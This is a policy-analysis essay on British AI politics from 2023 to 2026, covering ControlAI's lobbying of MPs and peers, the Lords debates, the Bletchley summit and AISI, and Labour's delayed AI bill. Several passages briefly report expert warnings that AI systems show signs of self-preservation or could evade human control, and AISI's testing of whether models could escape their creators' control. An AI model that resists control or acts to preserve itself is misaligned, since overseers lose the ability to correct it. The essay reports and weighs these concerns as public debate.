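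The meeting can take place without the experts knowing about it. The Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* originally reported that Hinton and Bengio supported ControlAI's campaign, and the newspaper later published a correction. Hinton and Bengio had signed the 2023 statement, which ControlAI cites.

#### What the politicians sign

At the end of a briefing, ControlAI asks the politician to sign its *Campaign Statement*. The statement begins by attributing to Nobel laureates, scientists and the heads of AI companies the view that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It then distinguishes specialised AI, which it credits with helping science, medicine and economic growth, from superintelligent AI, which it says "would compromise national and global security". It ends by calling on the government to keep its promise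 of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

The statement's wording makes it easier to sign than ControlAI's own aims would be. Signatories agree that experts have warned of extinction, which is a matter of record, but need not say the experts are right. The statement calls only for a law that Labour had already promised, not for a ban, so a Labour MP could sign it without departing from the party's manifesto. The claim about national security goes further than the rest, but it is about systems that do not exist yet.

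ControlAI has described the experts' position more strongly elsewhere. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, has the headline "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The 2023 statement said that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not say that the risks were equally large.

#### From signature to debate and bill

On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a short Lords debate on whether advanced AI would remain controllable. He thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech (Hansard, 2026). At least seven of the peers who spoke appear on ControlAI's list of supporters.

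Some of what they said closely resembles the briefings. García Martínez recommends giving politicians lines they can remember and repeat, including that AI is "grown, not built" and that Amodei once said his field understood perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. In the debate, Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee said that modern AI systems are not built piece by piece like a machine but grown, and Lord Goldsmith quoted the 3% remark. Clement-Jones used both lines three weeks later. All three have signed ControlAI's statement. Both lines were already in circulation, so the peers could have found them elsewhere, but the speeches are consistent with the briefings having worked as intended.

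Miotti's report says the campaign "led to" this debate and the one on 29 January. ControlAI clearly helped, but it was not the only influence. In his question, Fairfax quoted Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, who had recently warned of AI systems that might evade human control. The House of Lords Library, which provides impartial research to all peers, prepared a briefing for the debate, and Baroness Browning quoted another briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology.

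ControlAI had been asking for a law, and says it has since prepared a full draft bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers and presented it to No 10. It has also invited MPs to introduce the bill. Sobel, one of its signatories, worked with ControlAI on the proposal for emergency shutdown powers before he introduced his own bill in September. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that ControlAI was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

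### How successful has the campaign been?

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, is the most detailed assessment. It appeared in May 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, and reported that 125 politicians had signed within 16 months. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. A year earlier, García Martínez had put the figure at one in three.

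ControlAI had nine to 15 employees in this period, about three of whom worked on the British Parliament. The evaluators compared ControlAI's results with those of eight other British campaigns and concluded that its campaign was among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. They recommended giving ControlAI more money.

The evaluators are not independent of ControlAI. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found and still belong to. Torchbearer Community says it and ControlAI have sent 140,000 messages to lawmakers. ControlAI also supplied data for the evaluation and commented on a draft. The evaluators disclose all of this except the message count, and they invite criticism. Anyone can check the signatures against ControlAI's public list, so the conflict of interest matters most for how the evaluators chose their comparisons and interpreted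 the signatures.

#### The choice of comparisons

Two of the eight campaigns did not try to recruit members of a parliament. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors, and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. The Conservative Environment Network recruited MPs but asked them only to support broad principles. All eight campaigns were well known and relatively successful, so their recruitment speed is a demanding standard. Because the sample includes no failed campaigns, it cannot show how often campaigns recruit quickly and still fail.

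The evaluators' counting method also favours ControlAI. They put its rate at about 94 politicians a year, roughly twice that of Zero Hour, a climate campaign they consider its closest equivalent. But ControlAI's total includes members of devolved legislatures, who cannot vote at Westminster, and a large share of peers. Counting only MPs changes the comparison. The table assumes that half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories were MPs and divides each campaign's total by its length.

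| Campaign | All signatories per year | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (from 2024) | 94 | About 35 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, climate and nature (from 2020) | 45 | About 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, EU referendum (from 2011) | 87 | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask, climate (from 2005) | 118 | 118 | 10–20 |

ControlAI recruited MPs about as fast as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. It gained about 12 MPs a year per member of staff, compared with 17 to 35 for Zero Hour. This comparison is somewhat unfair to ControlAI, because the most willing supporters tend to sign early, and a campaign that has lasted more than five years will have a lower average. Zero Hour also had more than 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs. Even so, ControlAI leads only if politicians who have no vote in the Commons are counted.

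The evaluators argue that the result is more impressive because ControlAI started with no contacts, no celebrity backing and no existing public sentiment on the issue. Few politicians had ever discussed superintelligence, but the campaign could draw on the 2023 statement, years of interviews with Hinton and a promise in the governing party's manifesto. It also had favourable polling early on. By May 2025 García Martínez was showing politicians a YouGov survey, carried out with ControlAI, in which 79% supported a British AI regulator.

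#### Signatures and influence

The 48.5% figure describes politicians who agreed to a meeting. People who accept an invitation to discuss the dangers of AI are probably more receptive than those who ignore it, so ControlAI could not expect to persuade half of the House of Commons. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so some of the 125 signatories signed without a meeting.

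Signing a statement also does not commit an MP to a vote. The MPs who signed, about 47, are 7% of the Commons, and a Labour MP who signs in support of a Labour promise has not agreed to rebel against a Labour government. The King's Speech, eight days after the evaluators' count, announced no further regulation of AI. By contrast, the Queen's Speech included a climate bill 18 months into the Big Ask campaign.

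The signatures have helped recruit more people. ControlAI says that when it began work in Canada, Germany and the United States, it could tell politicians that dozens of their British counterparts already recognised the risk. The signatures also gave ControlAI allies who could speak publicly for the campaign. By July 2026 Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, was leading the campaign in Parliament, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026). She wanted the government to formally recognise superintelligent AI as a security threat and to invest in British AI.

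Events outside the campaign helped too. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* acknowledges that harms from AI were becoming harder to ignore. The evaluators cannot separate that effect from that of the briefings because they have no comparable group of politicians whom ControlAI did not contact.

The recommendation to give ControlAI more money also needs evidence about cost. The evaluators compared the campaigns by staff numbers, but the cost of staff varies. ControlAI lists its leader and many of its supporters on the page about its British work, but not its funders or budget.

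### Letters from constituents

ControlAI also provides online tools that help people write to their representatives. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in the UK. By May 2026, UK subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, and the evaluators estimated that five to ten politicians had signed because of the emails alone. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with roughly one for every two meetings.

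Letters can do more than the numbers show. An MP who has heard from constituents about AI may be more willing to accept a briefing, and if the MP then signs, the evaluators would credit the meeting rather than the letters. Letters also cost a campaign very little once it has built the tool. But 10,000 emails are not many for a national campaign. If all of them had gone to MPs, the 650 MPs would have received an average of about 15 each, spread over more than a year. An MP's staff could easily miss so few among letters about housing or benefits.

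García Martínez found that politicians were more likely to engage with AI risk when they could see that the public cared about it, so she brought recent newspaper articles as well as polls to her meetings. More often than not, the politician asked to keep them. A broadcast interview with Hinton can therefore influence an MP who never watches it, through the coverage that follows and the voters who write in.

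### Who meets ministers?

Most of ControlAI's meetings are with politicians who are not ministers. AI companies have far better access to the people who decide government policy. The evaluators counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI in official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. DSIT ministers held 314 of these, or nearly five a week. In those meetings, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1, by the evaluators' count. Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings with DSIT ministers, while non-industry voices totalled 28. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across all departments, and none at DSIT.

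These figures are approximate. The evaluation lists 314 DSIT meetings in one place and 350 in another. If 28 voices came from outside industry, a ratio of 8.7 to one implies about 244 from industry, or 272 in all, which matches neither total. Some meetings may have fitted neither category. These discrepancies are too small to reverse the imbalance.

The imbalance is harder to interpret. The evaluators warn that the companies' ministerial meetings and ControlAI's work are not directly comparable. ControlAI concentrates on backbench MPs and peers, who do not have to disclose their meetings. The official record therefore omits its 160 or more briefings, along with any meetings that companies held with the same people. García Martínez's account suggests that companies held many such meetings.

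The total is not a count of attempts to prevent regulation, because a minister's meeting with a company about a data centre, a public contract or a skills programme could also count as AI-related. The companies also do not all give ministers the same message, since the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI. The disclosures probably understate the companies' access, because they leave out special advisers and informal contact. They also leave out AISI, because ministers do not report meetings with their own officials.

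The count shows that the lead department heard from industry routinely and from everyone else only occasionally. A minister who has met a company several times will know its objections to a proposed law in detail, and an academic who gets one meeting a year has little chance to answer them.

### The Lords debate of 29 January 2026

Three weeks after Fairfax's debate, Hunt asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He, too, thanked ControlAI for its support. Ten peers spoke before the minister did, with an advisory limit of four minutes each. That left little time to explain how an AI system might escape control, and many of them relied on naming people who think it could.

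Hunt cited an essay that Amodei had published that week and a remark by Hassabis at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis had said that he would support a pause in AI development if other companies and countries joined in. "We should take him at his word," Hunt said. Foster made the same point. But Hassabis had not offered to stop on his own, and nobody had yet managed to get other companies and countries to join a pause.

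Foster also cited Hinton's view, from his latest *Newsnight* interview nine days earlier, that AI needed an international agreement like the one on chemical weapons. Clement-Jones quoted Bengio's warning that AI systems were showing "signs of self-preservation" and referred to Russell's work on how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. In these cases the peers reported the experts' concerns fairly but gave little of the evidence behind them.

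Peers can get details wrong when they cite experts. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, said that in a 2022 survey a majority of AI researchers had given at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the larger survey that AI Impacts ran a year later, a majority did so on only some versions of the question. He was right that many researchers take the risk seriously, but he overstated how much they agree.

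Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer and Oxford engineering professor, gave the fullest account of the disagreement. He placed Hinton at one end, as someone who thinks superintelligence is close, and LeCun at the other, with Amodei and Hassabis in between. After talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, he had concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He could question a minister directly, and he asked for something much more specific than a halt. He wanted ministers to consult on a law that would put AISI on a statutory footing and compel companies to open their models for testing.

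Five of the ten speakers supported a moratorium or a prohibition, including all four who appear on ControlAI's list. The other five opposed the idea or doubted that it could work. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham, also a Conservative, believed the warning and accepted that serious people put the risk at around 10%, but he opposed a one-sided moratorium because he was more afraid that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first.

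Academics also reached the debate with less publicity. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, asked how Ofcom could take on advanced AI when it was already struggling with its existing duties. The University of Glasgow (2026) later reported that he had drawn on research by Philip Schlesinger, who studies digital regulation at the university. Schlesinger's work bore directly on a practical problem that any AI law would have to solve, though it did not predict catastrophe.

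Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators already covered most AI systems at the point of use, and she described AISI's testing and a £15 million fund for alignment research. She said the government was prepared to take further action, but she could not "speculate on any further legislation". She added that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, 10 or 20 years, and ended by arguing that Britain would be safest if it became a global leader in developing and deploying AI.

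She did not mention a moratorium or extinction, and she gave Tarassenko no date for a consultation. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, read her answer as dismissing Hunt's proposal, which is reasonable, though she never rejected the proposal outright. The peers who wanted a moratorium thought that not knowing when superintelligence might arrive was a reason to act early, whereas she took it as a reason to gather more evidence first.

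On 3 February Baroness Berger asked the government when it expected superintelligence and what effect it would have on the country. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, which would have a significant impact on the economy and national security (Hansard (2026)). He did not name the experts. He also said that AISI was helping the government assess the risks.

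## Did the warnings of 2023 cause the Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute?

When peers pressed Baroness Lloyd about superintelligence in January 2026, she pointed to AISI's testing of models. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, had launched the institute in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Earlier that year, researchers had called for a pause in AI development, Hinton had left Google, and hundreds of experts had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. These warnings cannot fully explain the summit and the institute, because ministers had made some of the decisions before the warnings appeared. The warnings may have influenced later decisions, but the timing alone cannot prove it, because a great deal else happened in the same months.

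### Decisions that came before the warnings

The government first became interested in large language models, the technology behind chatbots, partly because experts feared that Britain was falling behind. In the AI Council's *The UK Large Language Models opportunity*, a draft memo from December 2022, a group of outside advisers urged ministers to build a "national and sovereign" capability. They warned of harms, including that hostile states might use the models to attack software or identify undercover agents, but they did not mention extinction.

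Ministers adopted a similar aim on 13 March 2023, when they updated the UK's foreign and defence policy. The update cited ChatGPT and Google's rival chatbot, Bard, and promised a task force to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models", which are large AI systems that people can use for many different tasks. The Spring Budget repeated the promise two days later. None of the year's best-known warnings had appeared yet. Expert advice may well have influenced this decision, but that advice concerned competitiveness and national security.

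The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, whose signature Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates to 29 March. The government published its white paper on AI regulation that same day. According to Inside Privacy's *UK Government Adopts a Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*, ministers planned neither a new AI law nor a new regulator, and the white paper developed a policy they had set out in 2022. The letter was at most a week old, so it could hardly have changed the white paper, and the white paper was not the government's answer to it.

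On 13 April Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, argued in the Financial Times that the race towards "God-like AI" had to slow down. Eleven days later the government announced £100 million for its Foundation Model Taskforce. The government had already promised the taskforce a month before Hogarth's essay, and its plans for the money had little to do with his fears. The UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes spending on infrastructure and public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the taskforce would prioritise safety, but mainly because people and businesses would need to trust AI before they adopted it.

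### The Downing Street meeting and the extinction statement

Hinton's departure from Google became public at the start of May. On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street. Their joint statement, published in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), says they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Sunak was therefore discussing existential risk with the companies six days before the extinction statement came out. The pause letter or Hinton's interviews could have put the subject on his agenda, but so could his advisers or the companies.

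Two people with knowledge of the meeting gave a fuller account in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). They said that after a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks and why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He then invited them to a summit and persuaded each of them to let British officials test new models before release.

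The dates in this account pose a problem, because the declaration sounds like the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, did not publish until 30 May. Sunak may have seen it early, since the organisers had to collect signatures before publishing. Alternatively, the sources may have combined two conversations, in which case the invitation to the summit might also belong to a later date. The joint statement confirms that the men discussed existential threats, but it does not mention a declaration, a summit or early access to models.

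The 22-word statement called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The organisers wrote in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* that they wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The Herald reported that more than 350 people signed, including the former Labour defence secretary Des Browne. Like ControlAI's home page, the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) exaggerated the statement; it put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

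Some people in the field were unimpressed by the warnings. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* quoted LeCun's remark that AI researchers usually reacted to such prophecies by "face palming".

The extinction statement was also easier for a government to accept than the pause letter because it did not recommend any policy. A prime minister could agree with it fully without promising a law, whereas the letter made a specific demand, which Britain never adopted. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also signed the statement but not the letter.

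Sunak quickly reposted the statement online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He told reporters about the benefits of AI, then said he had met the company heads the previous week to discuss safeguards and regulation. That meeting, his main evidence that the government was acting on the warning, took place before the warning was published.

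The table shows which of the three best-known warnings were already public when the government took each step.

| Government step in 2023 | Date | Pause letter | Hinton's departure | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of a task force | 13 March | No | No | No |
| White paper with no new AI law | 29 March | Yes, by a week at most | No | No |
| £100 million for the taskforce | 24 April | Yes | No | No |
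| Meeting with laboratory heads | 24 May | Yes | Yes | No |
| Announcement of the summit | 7 June | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Announcement of AISI | 26 October | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Was the summit already in preparation?

The UK Government announced the summit only eight days after the extinction statement. *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* mentioned that "dozens of leading experts" had warned of a danger to humanity the week before. The government evidently wanted people to see the summit as a response to that warning.

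But work on the summit had probably begun earlier. The announcement included comments from Hassabis, Amodei and executives at Microsoft, Palantir and the British AI firm Faculty, and it coincided with Sunak's visit to President Biden. About two months after the white paper, RNA News' *Rishi Sunak races to tighten rules for AI* also reported that Sunak was pressing allies for an agreement that could lead to a global regulator. If TIME's sources are right about the dates, he had invited the company heads to the summit before the extinction statement appeared.

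The most likely explanation is that the statement gave Sunak a strong public reason to announce an event he was already considering. It may also have made other governments more willing to attend. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers as "in a state of panic" when Sunak made the announcement. The pause letter and Hinton's interviews came early enough to have prompted the idea itself, but the timing also fits other explanations.

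### How the taskforce changed

The strongest evidence that the warnings mattered is the change in what the taskforce did. In June the government appointed Hogarth, who had publicly called for the AI race to slow down, as its chair. His essay may not have been the reason for the choice, since Sunak praised him as "one of the leading figures in UK tech" in the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

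In April the government presented the £100 million for its Foundation Model Taskforce largely as an investment in growth and public services. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and by late October Sunak was describing the same £100 million as "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world".

AISI grew out of this taskforce, and Hogarth stayed on as chair, according to the IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes*. AISI's staff began testing whether models could help people carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and whether models could escape their creators' control. The April announcement had said that Britain would be a "global standard bearer for AI safety", but had not described such tests.

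The warnings are a plausible cause of this change because most of it followed them, but they do not explain the original funding. Government insiders also told TIME that one reason for creating the institute was that democratic countries need to be able to examine AI for themselves if they want to influence decisions about it. That reason does not depend on the risk of extinction, and someone who worried only about terrorists using AI could agree with it.

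### Sunak's explanation

Sunak said that the warnings had influenced him. On 12 June he told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". He said this was why a country that wanted to lead on AI also had to lead on AI safety.

Sunak gave a fuller explanation at the Royal Society on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he quoted the extinction statement in full. He said that people need not lose sleep over the danger and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he also said that the consequences could be extremely serious, and that leaders had a responsibility to act when "so many of the biggest developers" warned of such risks. He then announced the AI Safety Institute and set out his aims for the summit.

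This version of the expected-loss argument is the clearest direct evidence of the warnings' influence. Sunak gave more weight to the developers' warnings than to those of independent academics. A company that says its own technology may be dangerous is harder to dismiss as hostile to business, which would have mattered to a prime minister who described himself as "pro-technology".

However, politicians do not always give their real reasons. Sunak had already decided to create the institute and host the summit when he made the speech, and quoting eminent scientists made both decisions easier to defend. The speech shows that he found the warnings useful and probably took them seriously, but it does not show that he would have acted differently without them.

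By then Sunak also had advice from the Government Office for Science, which had concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out a threat to humanity from AI. The Journal's *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* (2023) reports that, according to the office's paper, many experts thought the risk very unlikely, with "few plausible routes" to it. Sunak's speech reflected both points. Officials may have drawn on the public warnings when they wrote the paper, so its influence can't be fully separated from that of the warnings.

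Sunak repeated the warnings at home and also pressed other governments to accept them. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, reported that he wanted the summit's participants to recognise that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". If he had wanted only favourable coverage in Britain, he would have had little reason to negotiate over those words with other governments.

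### Other explanations

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably contributed to both the warnings and the government's actions. The pause letter defined its demand by reference to GPT-4, and ministers cited ChatGPT when they promised the taskforce. Chatbots gave journalists a reason to interview Hinton and ministers a reason to think about AI. This makes it easy to overestimate the effect of the warnings, because press coverage and government activity could have risen together even if ministers had ignored every letter.

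Sunak also wanted Britain to play a prominent international role after Brexit. In the June announcement, his government said leaving the EU allowed it to "act more quickly and agilely", and pointed to an AI sector worth £3.7 billion to the economy. This ambition was not entirely new. According to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, had worked closely with the Council of Europe on AI since 2020. In 2023, the Institute for Government, a think tank, saw a chance for Britain to lead, but asked whether it could do so on global rules before settling its own.

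The researchers had addressed their warnings to the whole world, so the wish for influence helps to explain why the first such summit took place in Britain. It explains the choice of subject less well. Sunak could have hosted a summit about AI and economic growth, which would also have brought company heads and foreign leaders to Britain and fitted the priorities of his April announcement more closely.

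The companies had a more direct influence. Hassabis and Amodei met Sunak in May, signed the extinction statement and supplied comments for the announcement of the summit. Company access and expert warnings therefore overlap as explanations, because some of the people warning the public were also advising the prime minister and could repeat their warning to him in private.

Some of his advisers also had ties to the industry. Matt Clifford, who advised on setting up the taskforce from April, co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in aspiring founders. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) reported that Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in the firm. Those ties are a reason to examine Clifford's advice closely, but they do not show what he advised. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* made a related complaint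 about the summit's closing publicity, when Sunak interviewed Musk on Musk's own social network and left some sweeping predictions unchallenged.

The evidence suggests that the 2023 warnings influenced what Sunak's government did about AI more than whether it did anything. Without them, Britain would still have had a taskforce with £100 million, and Sunak would probably still have looked for an international role in AI. It is much less likely that the taskforce would have become a body for testing dangerous capabilities, or that a Conservative prime minister would have asked other governments to acknowledge in writing that AI could cause a catastrophe. The extinction statement probably contributed less to these decisions than its fame suggests, because it appeared after much of the work had begun.

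### What the summit produced

At the summit on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. It recognised, as Sunak had wanted, that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories committed to cooperate on identifying and understanding the risks, but the declaration was not a treaty and contained no penalties.

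The participants also agreed to commission a scientific review. Sunak had proposed one modelled on those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, and Bengio agreed to lead what became the International AI Safety Report. Like Hogarth, he had warned governments about AI before receiving an official mandate to work on it. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits.

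The companies promised to give governments more access to their models. AISI had no power to stop a release, so Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* overstated the deal by saying it was to "vet" models before release. Britain also had no plans for a specific AI law. In his October speech, Sunak had asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand", and said that the government would first learn to test AI.

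That approach depended heavily on the companies' goodwill. Sunak had announced in June that they would give the government "early or priority access", but according to TIME, officials then had to work out what this meant. They asked for the models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run and examine the model without going through its developer. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property, and officials dropped the request after deciding that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

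Officials then worried that the companies might watch the tests and adjust their models to pass them. The companies agreed not to keep logs of AISI's tests on their servers and did not require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers kept classified information out of the models. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said they could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gives expert help with the first can also give it with the second.

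By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sunak's promise of early access had therefore led to tests. But the institute often did not publish its results or say whether a company had acted on them. Irving said that testing was not advanced enough to rule out every risk, so the institute could identify dangers but not certify a model as safe.

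In his October speech Sunak had said that the country should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". AISI gave the government its own testers, but the companies still decided whether to give them access to models. The government introduced no law in 2023 requiring developers to submit their models for testing, report serious problems or delay a release that failed a test.

In February 2024 the government responded to the consultation on the white paper but still did not introduce a bill. PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* reported that people in the technology industry were among those calling for urgent legislation.

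## Why did the promised AI law not appear between 2024 and summer 2026?

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, *Change* (2024), Labour promised the kind of law that Sunak's government had put off: "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Two years later, Labour was still in power but had published neither a bill nor a consultation on one.

The warnings continued throughout this period. Hinton gave his estimate of the risk of extinction on national radio in December 2024, and within another year more than 100 politicians had signed ControlAI's statement. Britain still had no AI law by summer 2026, even though the governing party had promised one, which suggests that expert warnings do not reliably lead to regulation.

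### What Labour promised

The pledge appears in the manifesto's chapter on economic growth, on the same page as promises to support the AI industry and remove planning barriers to data centres. In the same sentence as the pledge, Labour promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, which Parliament has since done. Labour did not mention extinction or loss of control, and it set no deadline for the pledge, although it promised legislation for its employment reforms within 100 days.

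The warnings of 2023 may have influenced Labour's pledge, which targeted the few companies developing the most advanced AI. A party worried mainly about biased recruitment software would have proposed regulating the employers who use it. Labour may also have chosen these companies because a law covering only a handful of firms, most of them American, would cost British business very little.

Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had described the plan in February 2024. He wanted a statutory code that would require AI companies to share information about their testing, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* adds that Labour intended to leave the companies' existing voluntary commitments in place and make sure they kept them. The plan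 was modest because it would have made compulsory much of what the companies had already said they would do.

The promise became vaguer once Labour was in office. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. *The King's Speech 2024* (Prime Minister's Office, 2024) names a bill in brackets after most of the promises in the speech, but not after this one. Its background notes cover 40 pieces of legislation, none of them an AI bill.

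Labour had promised a narrower law than the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI across the whole economy according to the risk of each use. Euronews (2024) reported that many people had expected a law similar to the EU's, but Labour had not announced even the narrower one. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) described the government as still exploring how to regulate.

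### How the date slipped

Nine days after the speech, Kyle said the government remained "committed to bringing forward AI legislation". More than a year later, PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025) quoted this to his successor. The expected date for the legislation changed several times after Kyle's statement.

| Date | What ministers said or the press reported | When a bill might appear |
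|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Kyle says the government is committed to legislation | No date |
| Autumn 2024 | Observers expect a draft bill | By the end of 2024 |
| March 2025 | The press reports a delay | Summer 2025, if at all |
| June 2025 | Kyle promises a "comprehensive" bill | The next session, from about May 2026 |
| January 2026 | Baroness Lloyd will not "speculate on any further legislation" | No date |
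| May 2026 | The King's Speech does not mention AI | No bill planned |

In June 2025 the bill's planned content changed as well as its date. TechMarketView (2025) reported that ministers had originally planned a short bill requiring companies to submit large language models to AISI for testing, but that Kyle now wanted a larger one that would also settle the dispute over AI and copyright. A larger bill takes longer to write and gives more people a reason to oppose it, and the testing requirement now depended on resolving the much harder copyright dispute.

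The wait was also longer than "the next session" might suggest. Parliamentary sessions often last about a year, but Full Fact's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) noted that Labour's second King's Speech came nearly two years after its first. Ministers could have introduced a bill at any point between the two speeches.

A consultation would have been easier than a law, because it commits a government to very little. In spring 2026, Computer Weekly's opinion article *The upcoming King's Speech* complained that a consultation had been due since the previous autumn and had still not appeared.

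*The King's Speech 2026* (2026), delivered on 13 May, does not mention artificial intelligence, to which the 2024 speech had given one sentence. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) found AI only "in the margins" of other proposals, chiefly the Regulating for Growth Bill, which contained the plan for regulatory sandboxes. These would relax rules for companies that use AI, rather than impose the new duties on AI developers that Labour had promised. The official briefing notes justified the sandboxes by saying that existing regulation could "slow innovation".

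LabourList's *King's Speech* (2026) reported on the day of the speech that the health secretary, Wes Streeting, was expected to resign and trigger a leadership contest. That may help to explain why the lack of an AI bill attracted little attention, but it can't explain why the bill was left out, because departments settle the list of bills well before the speech.

### The growth strategy

Public documents show that economic growth was the government's priority. As Ball noted, Prime Minister Keir Starmer repeatedly said that growth would depend partly on AI. In January 2025 he launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by Matt Clifford, Sunak's former adviser. It covered computing infrastructure and "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get power and planning approval more easily. In April 2026 the government added a £500 million fund to invest in British AI companies, according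 to Raconteur.

The government's growth strategy explains why an AI bill was never urgent, but the documents do not show that ministers shelved the bill for the sake of growth. Labour had promised to support the AI industry and to regulate its largest companies on the same page of its manifesto, so it evidently thought the two aims compatible. Kyle even presented legislation as a way to "realise the enormous benefits" of the technology. The growth strategy does not explain why ministers kept promising a bill, and it did not stop the government from giving employers new legal duties in the same session.

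### Washington

Donald Trump began his second term as president in January 2025. The next month his vice-president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which dozens of other countries, including China, signed.

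The British government said it refused to sign the declaration because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. This is plausible, since the declaration was not binding and contained much less about catastrophic risk than the one agreed at Bletchley. A government that wanted stricter safety rules could also have refused to sign, but it would then have had good reason to proceed with its own law, which Britain did not do. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes the refusal as widely seen as a reversal, and says that media reports linked both the refusal and the delayed bill to a wish to avoid American tariffs.

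Later that week Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name suited an American administration that disliked talk of AI safety. However, the institute continued to study loss of control and published findings on it that December, so the change did not mean that ministers had stopped taking the experts' gravest warnings seriously.

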